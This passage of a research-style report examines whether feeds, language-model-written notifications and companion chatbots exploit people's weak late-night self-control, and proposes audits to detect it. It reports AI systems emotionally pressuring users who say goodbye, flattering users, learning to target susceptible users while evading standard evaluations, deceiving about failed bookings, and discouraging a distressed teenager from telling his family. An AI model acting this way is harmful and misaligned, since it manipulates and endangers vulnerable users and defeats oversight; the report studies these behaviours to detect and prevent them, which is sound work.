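The published descriptions of these systems don't include voluntary quiet hours, in which the sender holds back non-urgent messages overnight, though the companies may apply them in other parts of their software. The limits in these descriptions apply equally at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., so they reduce the number of interruptions without protecting any hours for sleep.

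Penalizing the system when a user switches notifications off protects users somewhat better, because someone woken by a message may well switch them off. But the penalty mainly protects the sender's access to the user's phone. The system still records a success if a person who is awake at 1 a.m. clicks and then watches videos for an hour.

### Messages written by language models

Companies now also use language models to write notifications. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao et al., 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that writes several messages for a video in different styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A second model, trained on data about which of two messages got more clicks, then picks one. Where the new messages replaced the old ones, the click rate rose by 14.08 percent. The number of daily users rose by only 0.067 percent, so most of the extra clicks probably came from people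 who would have used the app that day anyway.

The researchers also explored training the writing model directly to win clicks. They warn that this can make it overemphasize celebrity names and specific numbers until the messages no longer match the videos. A system could therefore learn a misleading style without anyone asking for one. For now, the researchers use the click predictions only to choose between finished messages.

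*PushDualGen* (2026) describes a newer Kuaishou system in which one language model picks the video and can also write the message. It serves nearly a billion users. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) proposes a fuller design that writes several messages, picks the best, then chooses when to send it and feeds users' responses back into the system. One example is a restaurant message that mentions a rainy evening and suggests a new dish, instead of just telling the user to order pizza.

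A system that controls both wording and timing could learn which kinds of message work best at which hours. It might find that practical messages do well at lunchtime and suspenseful ones after midnight, much as a feed might learn to save tempting videos for the night. Companion chatbots that start conversations could learn this too. Agrawal warns that some groups may be more susceptible to certain tones or to urgency, and recommends checking whether the model that picks messages exploits this. The same check could compare hours of the day. But the Kuaishou test reports only overall click rates, so it doesn't show whether the best wording changes at night.

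### Free time or weak restraint

A high response rate at a late hour, like heavy night use, may only mean that someone is free then. The Kuaishou timing model predicted clicks better when it distinguished workdays from rest days, which suggests that people's schedules matter. Tiredness could also explain this result, since people's sleep differs between workdays and weekends too.

In the same test, watch time rose by 0.066 percent, which could be chance. If the better-timed notifications had mostly reached people when they couldn't stop watching, we might expect a larger rise. But this is an average over all users and hours, so a few people could still have had longer sessions at night.

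Late messages can also work badly. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026) studied a WhatsApp chatbot that sends health advice to mothers in Nigeria. Mothers were 23 percentage points less likely to read a message within six hours if it arrived after 10 p.m. than if it arrived in the morning. They were about as likely to read it eventually, so most late messages probably waited until morning. Only 266 messages went out at night, 193 of them in one campaign, but the result was similar when the researchers left out any single campaign. A system that learned from how soon these mothers read their messages would send fewer at night.

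## Companion chatbots and late-night conversation

A companion chatbot could keep a tired person up in ways that a feed can't, because it can reply when they write "I should go to bed". Several popular companion apps often respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure, and experiments show that such replies make people stay longer. In simulations, chatbots trained on user feedback have learned to pick out susceptible users. But these studies didn't compare different times of day, so they don't show that chatbots treat people differently at night.

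### How engagement enters a chatbot

Developers can optimize a chatbot directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this on its companion app. The company trained a second model to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70 percent longer and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30 percent.

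In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. That rule penalizes replies that let a conversation end. If someone writes "goodnight", a reply that draws out one more message will score better than "sleep well", which the user will usually leave unanswered.

Training on user ratings is a less direct way to optimize for engagement. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot to write replies that users would mark with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28 percent more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

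After this training, the share of the chatbot's replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, in one case in reply to a greeting. The effect of user feedback therefore depends on what users reward. A chatbot trained on hearts might say goodnight too early, while one trained to keep users replying might avoid saying it.

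Engagement can also influence which finished version of a model a developer chooses. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which compares chat models, measures engagement by the average time spent per visiting user. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o on some ChatGPT users in April 2025. Users preferred one version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

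According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had also trained this version with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse.

Total usage doesn't show what time of day a new version gains its extra use. Suppose people send a tenth of their messages between midnight and 5 a.m., and a new version increases only those messages, by 20 percent. Total messages will rise by 2 percent, which could look like a small improvement at all hours. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI therefore has less reason to prolong a single night's chat, but a nightly habit would still count as success.

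A companion app can also message the user first. This works like a notification, except that a language model can base the message on their last conversation, for example by asking how a job interview went. The system could learn when each user usually answers. The user might find such a message harder to ignore than an advertisement, because leaving a friend's question unanswered feels rude.

### How a chatbot could know the hour

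A language model has no clock, but the developer can put the date and time in the hidden instructions for each conversation. In a transcript that Han and colleagues published, one of Meta's test versions wished a user a good rest of "your Saturday". The model may have received the day in its instructions, picked it up from the conversation or guessed.

Memory of earlier chats is another source, since it might include that someone works nights or usually writes when they can't sleep. The current conversation can also be enough. Chai's scoring model took the most recent part of the conversation as input, so it could have responded to a mention of insomnia without being given the time.

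A user's messages can also reveal more than the time of day does. Someone who writes "I can't sleep and I have work at seven" is losing sleep and would rather not be.

### What people ask at night

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025 with Microsoft's Copilot, which is a general assistant rather than a companion. The sample excluded business and school accounts. Software assigned each conversation to one of 30 topics, and the researchers ranked the topics by how common they were at each hour.

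Religion and philosophy ranked higher from late at night until dawn. On phones, health and fitness was the top topic at every hour, and entertainment ranked higher in the evening and late at night than during business hours. On desktop computers, personal growth and wellness, a category that includes mental health, reached the top ten in June but not in July.

These figures are ranks, so a topic can rise even when people discuss it less. Suppose that at 3 p.m. people have 1,000 conversations about work, 300 about travel and 200 about religion. At 3 a.m. they have 80 about work, 12 about religion and 8 about travel. Religion has risen from third place to second because travel conversations fell more steeply, even though conversations about religion fell from 200 to 12 and their share slipped from 13 to 12 percent.

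Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people may bring such questions to Copilot at night because nobody else is awake. People who use it at 3 a.m. may also differ from those who use it in the afternoon. In either case, the study describes only what users bring to Copilot, so it doesn't show how Copilot affects them.

The researchers also propose that chatbots adapt their personality to the device, with more empathy on phones and more efficiency on desktops. A developer could similarly adapt a chatbot's personality to the time of day. A warmer chatbot at 3 a.m. might comfort someone who is worrying, or make the conversation harder to leave.

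### Learning which users are susceptible

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a chatbot trained on user feedback would learn to treat susceptible people differently. In the most relevant test, one language model wrote profiles and opening messages for people struggling with habits such as gambling, smoking or drinking. The chatbot, a small model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), replied as a therapist would. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the cycle.

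Some simulated users were susceptible, meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their habit. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. In one published example, a trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets.

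The researchers then changed the clues. In one version, half of the users were susceptible, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use profiles that described people as gullible. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by how they continued. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

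The colour test is the closest parallel to the time of day, because it shows that an arbitrary clue can trigger manipulation if it predicts higher ratings. But the hour would not separate the two groups perfectly, as colour did. Suppose everyone rates a sound reply 7, while a manipulative reply gets 9 from susceptible users and 4 from the rest. Manipulation then earns a higher average rating only if more than 60 percent of users are susceptible. If that share rose from 10 percent by day to 20 percent at night, manipulation would still earn a lower average rating, so the hour alone would not trigger it. The share might exceed 60 percent among users who, late at night, also send a message such as "I can't sleep, please don't go".

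Each simulated user's susceptibility was also fixed, whereas a dip in self-control is temporary. The version with identical openings suggests that a chatbot could detect a temporary state from the conversation, but Williams and colleagues did not test that.

Their results also show that such behaviour could easily go unnoticed. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a ticket-booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of booking instead. An evaluation that averages over all users and hours could similarly miss a problem that appears only late at night.

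### When users say goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a chatbot, as they would to a friend. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations across three collections, and more often in longer conversations. They then tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

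On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss.

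De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps do this because of developers' instructions or because of training. Chai's low rate is weak evidence that engagement training isn't the only cause, because Chai had said two years earlier that it selected replies to keep people chatting. It may have changed its method since then.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

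| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| There is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

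The hint at one more thing produced about 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, though the largest effect given in the paper's abstract is 14 times. The ratio is so high because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds, so they would lose little sleep unless it led to a longer conversation or the chatbot kept doing it.

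Questionnaire answers suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the hint and out of anger after several of the other replies, not because they expected to enjoy it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept talking, and in 75.4 percent of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

This is better evidence of unwanted use than watch time, because people said they wanted to stop. But the researchers told them when to say goodbye, and nothing important depended on leaving, so they had less reason to go than someone who has to be up at six.

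The hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The begging and the arm-grabbing clearly raised those ratings, but the hint did not. A company that wanted to keep its users would therefore have a reason to avoid begging, but not to avoid the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

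### A goodbye at bedtime

Bedtime goodbyes would be a good test of whether companion chatbots exploit low self-control at night, because users state a considered goal just as they are tempted to stay. When someone writes "I need to sleep", researchers don't have to infer that goal from the person's behaviour. They can also ask people who stayed whether they were glad the next morning.

Researchers could test whether a chatbot applies more pressure at night by sending it the same goodbye messages at 3 p.m. and at midnight, or by replaying one conversation with only the clock changed. A larger share of manipulative replies at midnight would be evidence that the chatbot targets late-night users.

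The same reply might also work better on a tired person. To test that, researchers could randomly assign neutral and manipulative replies to volunteers at both hours and compare how much time the manipulation added at each hour. The manipulation might instead work less well at midnight, because a very sleepy person may not care what the chatbot was going to say.

De Freitas and colleagues did not compare times of day, and the goodbyes in their main experiment gave no reason for leaving, such as needing to sleep.

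### When nobody else is awake

A long conversation at night can also be good for someone. Moods tend to be worse then, and a distressed person may have no friend they can call. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that AI companions reduce loneliness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or professional help. A chatbot that shut down at midnight would remove this support when people have the fewest alternatives. Even a rule that chatbots accept every goodbye would need exceptions, since a goodbye from someone who has talked about suicide may be a warning.

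Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse well-being. They stress that this is a correlation, and people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, which sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. These cases don't show how common such harm is or whether it happens more at night. But someone with nobody else to talk to may well talk to a chatbot for long enough that its safeguards can weaken.

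Users' loyalty to a chatbot isn't enough to show whether it is helping them. In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, many of its remaining users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o every day. They clearly valued it, but people can be just as loyal to something they depend on and wish they could leave.

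### Break reminders and other limits

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users in long sessions a pop-up with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and buttons marked "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". California's companion chatbot law requires operators to give break reminders to users they know are minors.

OpenAI's reminder depends on the length of the session, not the hour, so it may appear during a long afternoon of work with ChatGPT but never during a ten-minute chat at 3 a.m. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the reminders to feel natural and helpful, but gave no figures on whether they shortened sessions. The effect needs measuring, because celebrity sleep reminders on the Chinese short-video platform, though well meant, increased night-time use.

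OpenAI has made it easier to reach crisis hotlines and begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It also announced controls that let parents switch off ChatGPT's memory on a teenager's account. Switching off memory would remove one source of information about the teenager's sleep and moods, but in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot could identify susceptible users from the conversation alone.

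Newer models may also respond better to people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in 2025 found GPT-5 safer, but that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. It also responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, and these could include someone who writes at 3 a.m. that they can't stop.

Developers could also have their chatbots accept an ordinary goodbye without pressing the user to stay. This would protect tired users even if the chatbot didn't know the time, and Flourish did it in all 200 of its test conversations.

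## How an audit could detect it

An audit must test whether a system serves more regretted content when a person's self-control is low, and whether it does so because it has adapted to those hours. A platform could test this with a randomized trial, but outsiders have to use weaker methods. Researchers have audited TikTok and YouTube many times but have rarely looked at the time of day.

### The quantity to measure

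We can write the effect as a difference of differences:

targeting = (N_low − N_rested) − (C_low − C_rested)

Each term is the share of served items that a person regrets on reflection. N is the normal system, and C is a comparison system that differs only in that it can't treat the low-control window differently. "Low" means the person's low-control window, and "rested" means that person's other hours.

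Suppose the normal feed's regretted share rises from 30 percent in rested hours to 42 percent in the low-control window, while the comparison feed's share rises from 30 to 36 percent. Targeting is then 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points. The normal feed's increase alone would give 12, which is too high because regret can rise at night under any feed. For example, people who lost sleep may regret videos they would have happily watched at lunchtime.

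Counting only regretted items keeps an audit from mistaking most changes of taste for exploitation. If someone prefers comedy to news at night and doesn't regret it the next day, extra comedy doesn't raise the regretted share. But a system can also misjudge a real change of taste and recommend videos that people dislike. Auditors can distinguish these mistakes from exploitation by checking how long people watched. Mistakes should reduce viewing time, while exploitation increases it, especially when people are tired.

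The auditors also have to decide when each person's self-control is likely to be low. Sleep records are a better basis for this than clock time, since people keep different hours. Because the evidence on when self-control dips is mixed, auditors should choose their definition of this period before they see the results.

### A randomized trial

In the strongest design, auditors randomly assign users to the normal system or a comparison system, then ask both groups which items they regret. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in how the share of items they regret changes at night must come from the system or from chance.

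The platform could build the comparison system by withholding the hour from the model's inputs or by freezing the night policy, which means ranking night sessions with a rule trained only on daytime responses. Freezing is the stricter test, because a model without the hour can still learn from night sessions through other signals. But freezing also removes harmless adaptation, such as slower songs at bedtime, so auditors should compare how satisfied the two groups are overall.

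The two systems need separate training data, so that what the normal system learns at night doesn't leak into the comparison system. Withholding the hour from the comparison system can push tempting content into its daytime feed, so the auditors should report all four shares as well as the final difference.

Platforms have already run trials with parts of this design, including the sleep-reminder experiment and ByteDance's test of hourly taste profiles. A morning survey about regret would have made both much more informative.

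### Replaying a request with a different clock

An auditor with access to the system could replay a stored request for a feed and change only the time, from 2 p.m. to 2 a.m. If the top 100 videos included 30 tempting ones in the afternoon version and 34 in the night version, the change in time would account for the four extra, because the user and the candidate videos would be the same in both.

A replay is quick and doesn't expose anyone to a worse feed, but it tests only the clock's direct effect. If the system responds to slow scrolling instead, the ranking won't change, because the stored request contains the same scrolling speed in both versions. An auditor can vary the scrolling speed too, but some combinations of inputs may never occur in real life, and a model's scores for them could be unreliable. A replay also can't show whether the user would have regretted the four additional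 videos.

Outsiders can't easily run such an audit. Changing a phone's clock probably has no effect if the platform's servers keep their own time, and faking another time zone also changes the user's apparent location. Meta ran a related test, looking for a 24-hour pattern in its ads model, but it concerned clicks rather than regret.

### Logs from random recommendations

Ordinary viewing logs are hard to interpret because the system chose what each person saw. If prank videos get long viewing times at night, the system may have shown them only to people who love pranks. Random recommendations avoid this problem. For *KuaiRand* (2022), a public dataset, researchers inserted randomly chosen videos into Kuaishou users' feeds for two weeks without telling them. They made millions of insertions and recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks and viewing time.

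An auditor could use viewing logs to test whether watch time rises more at night for tempting videos than for others. The auditor would label each video as tempting or not, then compare how long the same person watched each kind by day and by night.

KuaiRand was built for evaluating recommendation methods, not for comparing behavior at different hours. Its random insertions can show what the feed could gain by serving certain videos at 2 a.m., but not what it normally serves then. The viewing log also doesn't show whether users regretted what they watched, so someone would have to collect those labels separately.

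### Donated histories and morning surveys

Researchers who have no help from a platform can ask its users to donate their histories, which European data protection law lets people download. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, used this method to study TikTok use, including its time of day. They surveyed 1,590 users about symptoms of addiction, such as conflict and withdrawal, and classed 27 percent as highly likely to be addicted. They also analysed histories donated by 107 of the respondents, which covered more than 4.2 million video views.

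Users in the highly likely addicted group did 44 percent of their viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., compared with 50 and 51 percent in the other two groups, so they did more of it in the evening and at night. But the study didn't compare what TikTok showed people at each hour, and it counted night as starting at 6 p.m., long before most people are tired.

Viewing records were also a poor substitute for asking people. Yang and colleagues trained a model to identify the highly likely addicted group from viewing time, sessions and similar measures, but it found fewer than half of the group. Usage data may predict regret just as poorly.

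*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring regret itself. For a week, 17 Android users let an app take screenshots every five seconds during a sample of their phone sessions. The app asked why they had opened each app, and at 8 p.m. it reminded them to review that day's screenshots and rate how much they regretted each session. Participants regretted aimless use the most. Within social media, they regretted recommended posts and comments more than messages to friends. The researchers recorded when each session began, but they mainly compared regret by intention and activity, not by hour.

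An audit could adapt this method to the night. The 8 p.m. reminder would reach someone 19 hours after a 1 a.m. session, so the questions should come the next morning. The audit should also ask about individual videos, because a person who overslept may regret the whole session even if every video was good. A question such as "Do you wish the app had not shown you this last night?" focuses more closely on what the feed did. The app should not ask about intentions at 1 a.m., because the question "why are you here" might be enough to make a tired person put the phone down.

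Auditors should also compare a night with the day before it, not with an afternoon two months earlier, because users' interests change quickly. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok watch histories, found that a person's top five groups of similar videos accounted for about half of their watch time in a day, but only 22 percent over six months.

Donated data have two larger weaknesses. Only about 7 percent of the people surveyed in the TikTok addiction study donated usable histories, and those willing to share may differ from everyone else. The data also come only from the normal system, so they can supply the first bracket of the formula but not the second. A night-time rise in regret would therefore suggest targeting without proving it.

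### Automated accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers program fake accounts to behave like users and record what the platform recommends. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran accounts in pairs. The two accounts scrolled through 250 videos at the same time and differed in one respect, such as their location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed creators. The researchers repeated this four times, about a day apart. A pair of identical accounts showed how much two feeds differ by chance.

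The researchers didn't test the effect of time of day. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) apparently didn't either. It ran its accounts only between 9 a.m. and 2 a.m. US Eastern time to make them look realistic. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used automated accounts to study which content and languages YouTube promotes in Kyrgyzstan, which also concerns users' interests and location rather than the time of day.

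An automated account doesn't get tired or feel regret, so it can't reproduce a lapse in self-control, but it can test whether a feed can learn a daily pattern. One account could watch prank videos to the end only after midnight, while a second account watched the same number to the end only in the afternoon. After two weeks, both would watch every video for the same length of time. If the first account still received more prank videos than the second at night, and fewer by day, the feed must have learned when each account watched them.

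*AutoLike* (2025) takes a more flexible approach, using reinforcement learning to steer an account towards a chosen kind of content. Auditors could set it to look for tempting videos and count how many steps it needs at 3 p.m. and at 3 a.m. Fewer steps at night would show that such videos are easier to reach then, though perhaps because fewer other videos are available.

Findings from automated accounts can go out of date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits. An earlier audit found that following an account affected recommendations the most, but three and a half years later, they found that watch time did. TikTok may have changed, but the follow button also seemed not to work on the website they used, and TikTok may have ignored some of the fake accounts' likes. If a feed treats suspected bots differently,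 an audit that uses automated accounts could miss time-targeting altogether.

### Replaying a conversation with a chatbot

Chatbots are easier to replay than feeds because a conversation is just text. An auditor could extend the bedtime-goodbye test to signs of tiredness by creating four versions of one conversation. The hidden instructions give the time as 3 p.m. in two versions and 1 a.m. in the other two. At each hour, one version includes a sign of tiredness, such as "I have work at seven and I can't sleep", and the other has a neutral remark of similar length. The auditor then collects many replies to each version and counts how many pressure the user to stay.

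The warning sign would be more pressure to keep chatting when the hour is late or the user is tired. A different reply isn't enough by itself, since a good chatbot should respond to tiredness, perhaps by suggesting sleep. The auditor should compare only the next reply, because once the chatbot's answers differ, the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer make sense. If the chatbot has a memory, the test should also cover accounts whose users mentioned insomnia on earlier days.

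Replies vary by chance, so an auditor needs enough of them to detect a real change. On the five manipulative apps in the goodbye study, 37 percent of replies were manipulative. With 200 replies at each hour, an auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from that rate to about 51 percent. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 42 percent, the auditor would need about 1,500 replies at each hour.

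The company could also run the same test on the model before and after training it for engagement. If the night-time pressure appeared only after this training, the training would be the likely cause. Outsiders usually can't change the time stated in a commercial companion app's hidden instructions, but they can send the same messages at both times of day. None of the chatbot experiments described earlier did this.

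### Three traps

The first problem is that other inputs can reveal the hour even after the platform removes it. Suppose a model without the clock can still produce 80 percent of the targeting by using session length and scrolling speed. A trial that compares it with the normal system will then measure a true effect of 5 points as 1 point, and the platform may conclude that it has no problem. Auditors can check for this by training a separate model to guess the hour, or how long someone has been awake, from the remaining inputs. If the guesses are good, the comparison system still has access to that information, and freezing the night policy is a better test.

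The supply of videos can also change at night. Fewer people in a country upload videos at 3 a.m., live streams end, and a larger share of new material may come from places where it is daytime. If tempting videos make up 30 percent of what is available by day and 36 percent at night, a feed that chose at random would show a 6-point gap. Replays avoid this problem by using the same candidate videos twice, and trials avoid it by running both systems at the same time. Researchers using donated histories can't rule out a change in supply unless they can also find out what else was available.

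An audit that measures only the difference between day and night would miss a feed that exploits users equally at all hours. If users regret 50 percent of the videos at every hour, the feed would score zero for targeting, but it would still be worse for them than a feed that goes from 10 percent by day to 15 percent at night. A platform could even reduce its targeting score by making the daytime feed as bad as the night one. An audit therefore has to report the regretted share alongside the difference.

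### Clock changes, time zones and shift work

Events outside a platform's control sometimes shift clock time relative to users' body clocks. Researchers who can't run a trial can use these events as natural experiments if they have records of what the feed showed.

When clocks go forward in spring, 11 p.m. comes an hour earlier in the body's daily rhythm. If a feed's night-time mix depends on the clock, the mix will also come an hour earlier for people whose bodies haven't adjusted. If it depends on signs of tiredness, it should appear later than usual by the clock for a few days. Researchers could compare these users with people in a nearby region that doesn't change its clocks. The clock change is better for identifying which signal a feed uses than for measuring exploitation, because losing an hour of sleep probably has little effect on self-control.

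Auditors can compare feeds across a time-zone border at any time of year. When it is 10 p.m. in one town, it may be 11 p.m. in another a few miles away. The sun sets at nearly the same moment in both towns, and the same videos are available worldwide, so a sharp difference between their feeds would suggest that the system uses the local clock. But work, school and television also follow the clock, so people on the two sides may go to bed at different moments. Neighbouring towns can also differ in other ways, and few people live close to most of these borders.

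Shift work moves a person's sleep by much more than an hour. A nurse who alternates between day and night shifts may be rested at 3 a.m. one week and, in another, exhausted at 9 a.m. after a night shift. If the feed follows the nurse's tiredness, regretted videos should shift from night to morning when the nurse moves to night shifts. A feed that follows only the clock will show the same mix at 3 a.m. whether the nurse is working or up late. The best data would come from rosters that the employer sets, because people who choose night work may differ from those who don't. Even then, a night shift changes when someone is free and whom they can talk to, as well as how tired they are.

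### How many people an audit needs

An audit of a feed needs far more data than most outside studies collect. Suppose that auditors have labelled each video as tempting or not, using ratings from people who regretted similar videos. They want to tell a 30 percent share of tempting videos from a 32 percent share. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of videos they need in each group is

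n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.32, that gives about 8,400. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance.

A difference of differences compares two systems, each in low-control and rested hours, so it has four groups of videos. Chance affects the share measured in every group, so if the share is 32 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other three, detecting the difference takes about 16,600 videos per group.

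This still assumes that every video is independent, but some people's feeds contain more tempting videos than others'. If each user supplies m videos and the correlation between videos from the same user is ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 videos per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The table shows how the result depends on the number of videos per user.

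| Videos per user | Videos per cell | Users per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24,100 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 847,000 | 850 |

Once there are 100 videos from each person, collecting ten times as many hardly reduces the number of people needed. The 107 donors in the TikTok study would be too few for this purpose, even with about 40,000 views each.

These figures assume different people in every cell. Comparing each person's low-control hours with their own rested hours removes stable differences between people. In the best case, with 100 videos from each person at each time, about 160 users per system would be enough. The real number is probably between 160 and 990, because people also differ in how much their feeds change at night.

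Labelling errors further increase the number of people the audit needs. If one in ten videos of each kind is mislabelled, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.6, and the audit needs over 50 percent more people. In the screenshot study by Guo and colleagues, a language model sorting images into seven kinds of activity agreed with human raters on about 79 percent of them. Judging whether a video is tempting is probably harder.

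A large platform could quickly recruit enough people for a trial. The sleep-reminder analysis alone covered 200,000 users. The main obstacle for outsiders is access to data on this scale.

### Who can get the data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts anyone can see, and Article 40(4) covers internal data, which researchers can get only after a national regulator has vetted them.

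Only the second route offers most of what a timing audit needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of data that researchers may request, including what individual users saw and how they responded, the data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform compares two versions of a feature. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can object that the data don't exist, so researchers probably can't use this route to make it run a new trial.

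Research under Article 40(4) must concern a systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it. Yang and colleagues point out that the act's preamble mentions behavioural addiction, so an audit of late-night feeds could plausibly qualify.

The vetted route opened in late October 2025 and moved slowly in 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites an EU official who said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. The catalogues in which platforms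 must describe their data were also still superficial, so it is hard to know whether a company keeps, for example, the score it gave each video at each hour.

One rejected application shows how demanding the process is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on paid political content on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which decides on applications for TikTok data, refused on February 19, 2026, finding fault with five of seven points. Its objections included that the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it wanted, had not shown that it could keep the data secure, and had not proved that its members were researchers, because the documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure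 and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. A timing audit could expect at least as much scrutiny, because it would ask for intimate records of when people are awake.

Public data are easier to get but less useful here, because even complete access to public posts wouldn't show which of them a particular person saw at 2 a.m. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) also notes earlier findings that the data platforms release under Article 40(12) differ from what ordinary users see, and that each platform sets its own procedures. The Commission has begun to enforce this part of the law. It fined X, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan for giving researchers access, which X has six months to carry out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

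Article 40 covers chatbots only partly. In August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*) because the act has no category for AI systems. It is unclear how far researchers could use that status to study ordinary late-night conversations. Companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU fall outside Article 40.

Users can donate their data to researchers without a regulator's approval. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes data donation as a complement to platform access, because participants decide what to share but can share only what the platform lets them download. Researchers could combine the two, using donors' sleep records to identify when their self-control is likely to be low, their morning ratings to measure regret, and the platform's records to see what else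 it could have shown them.

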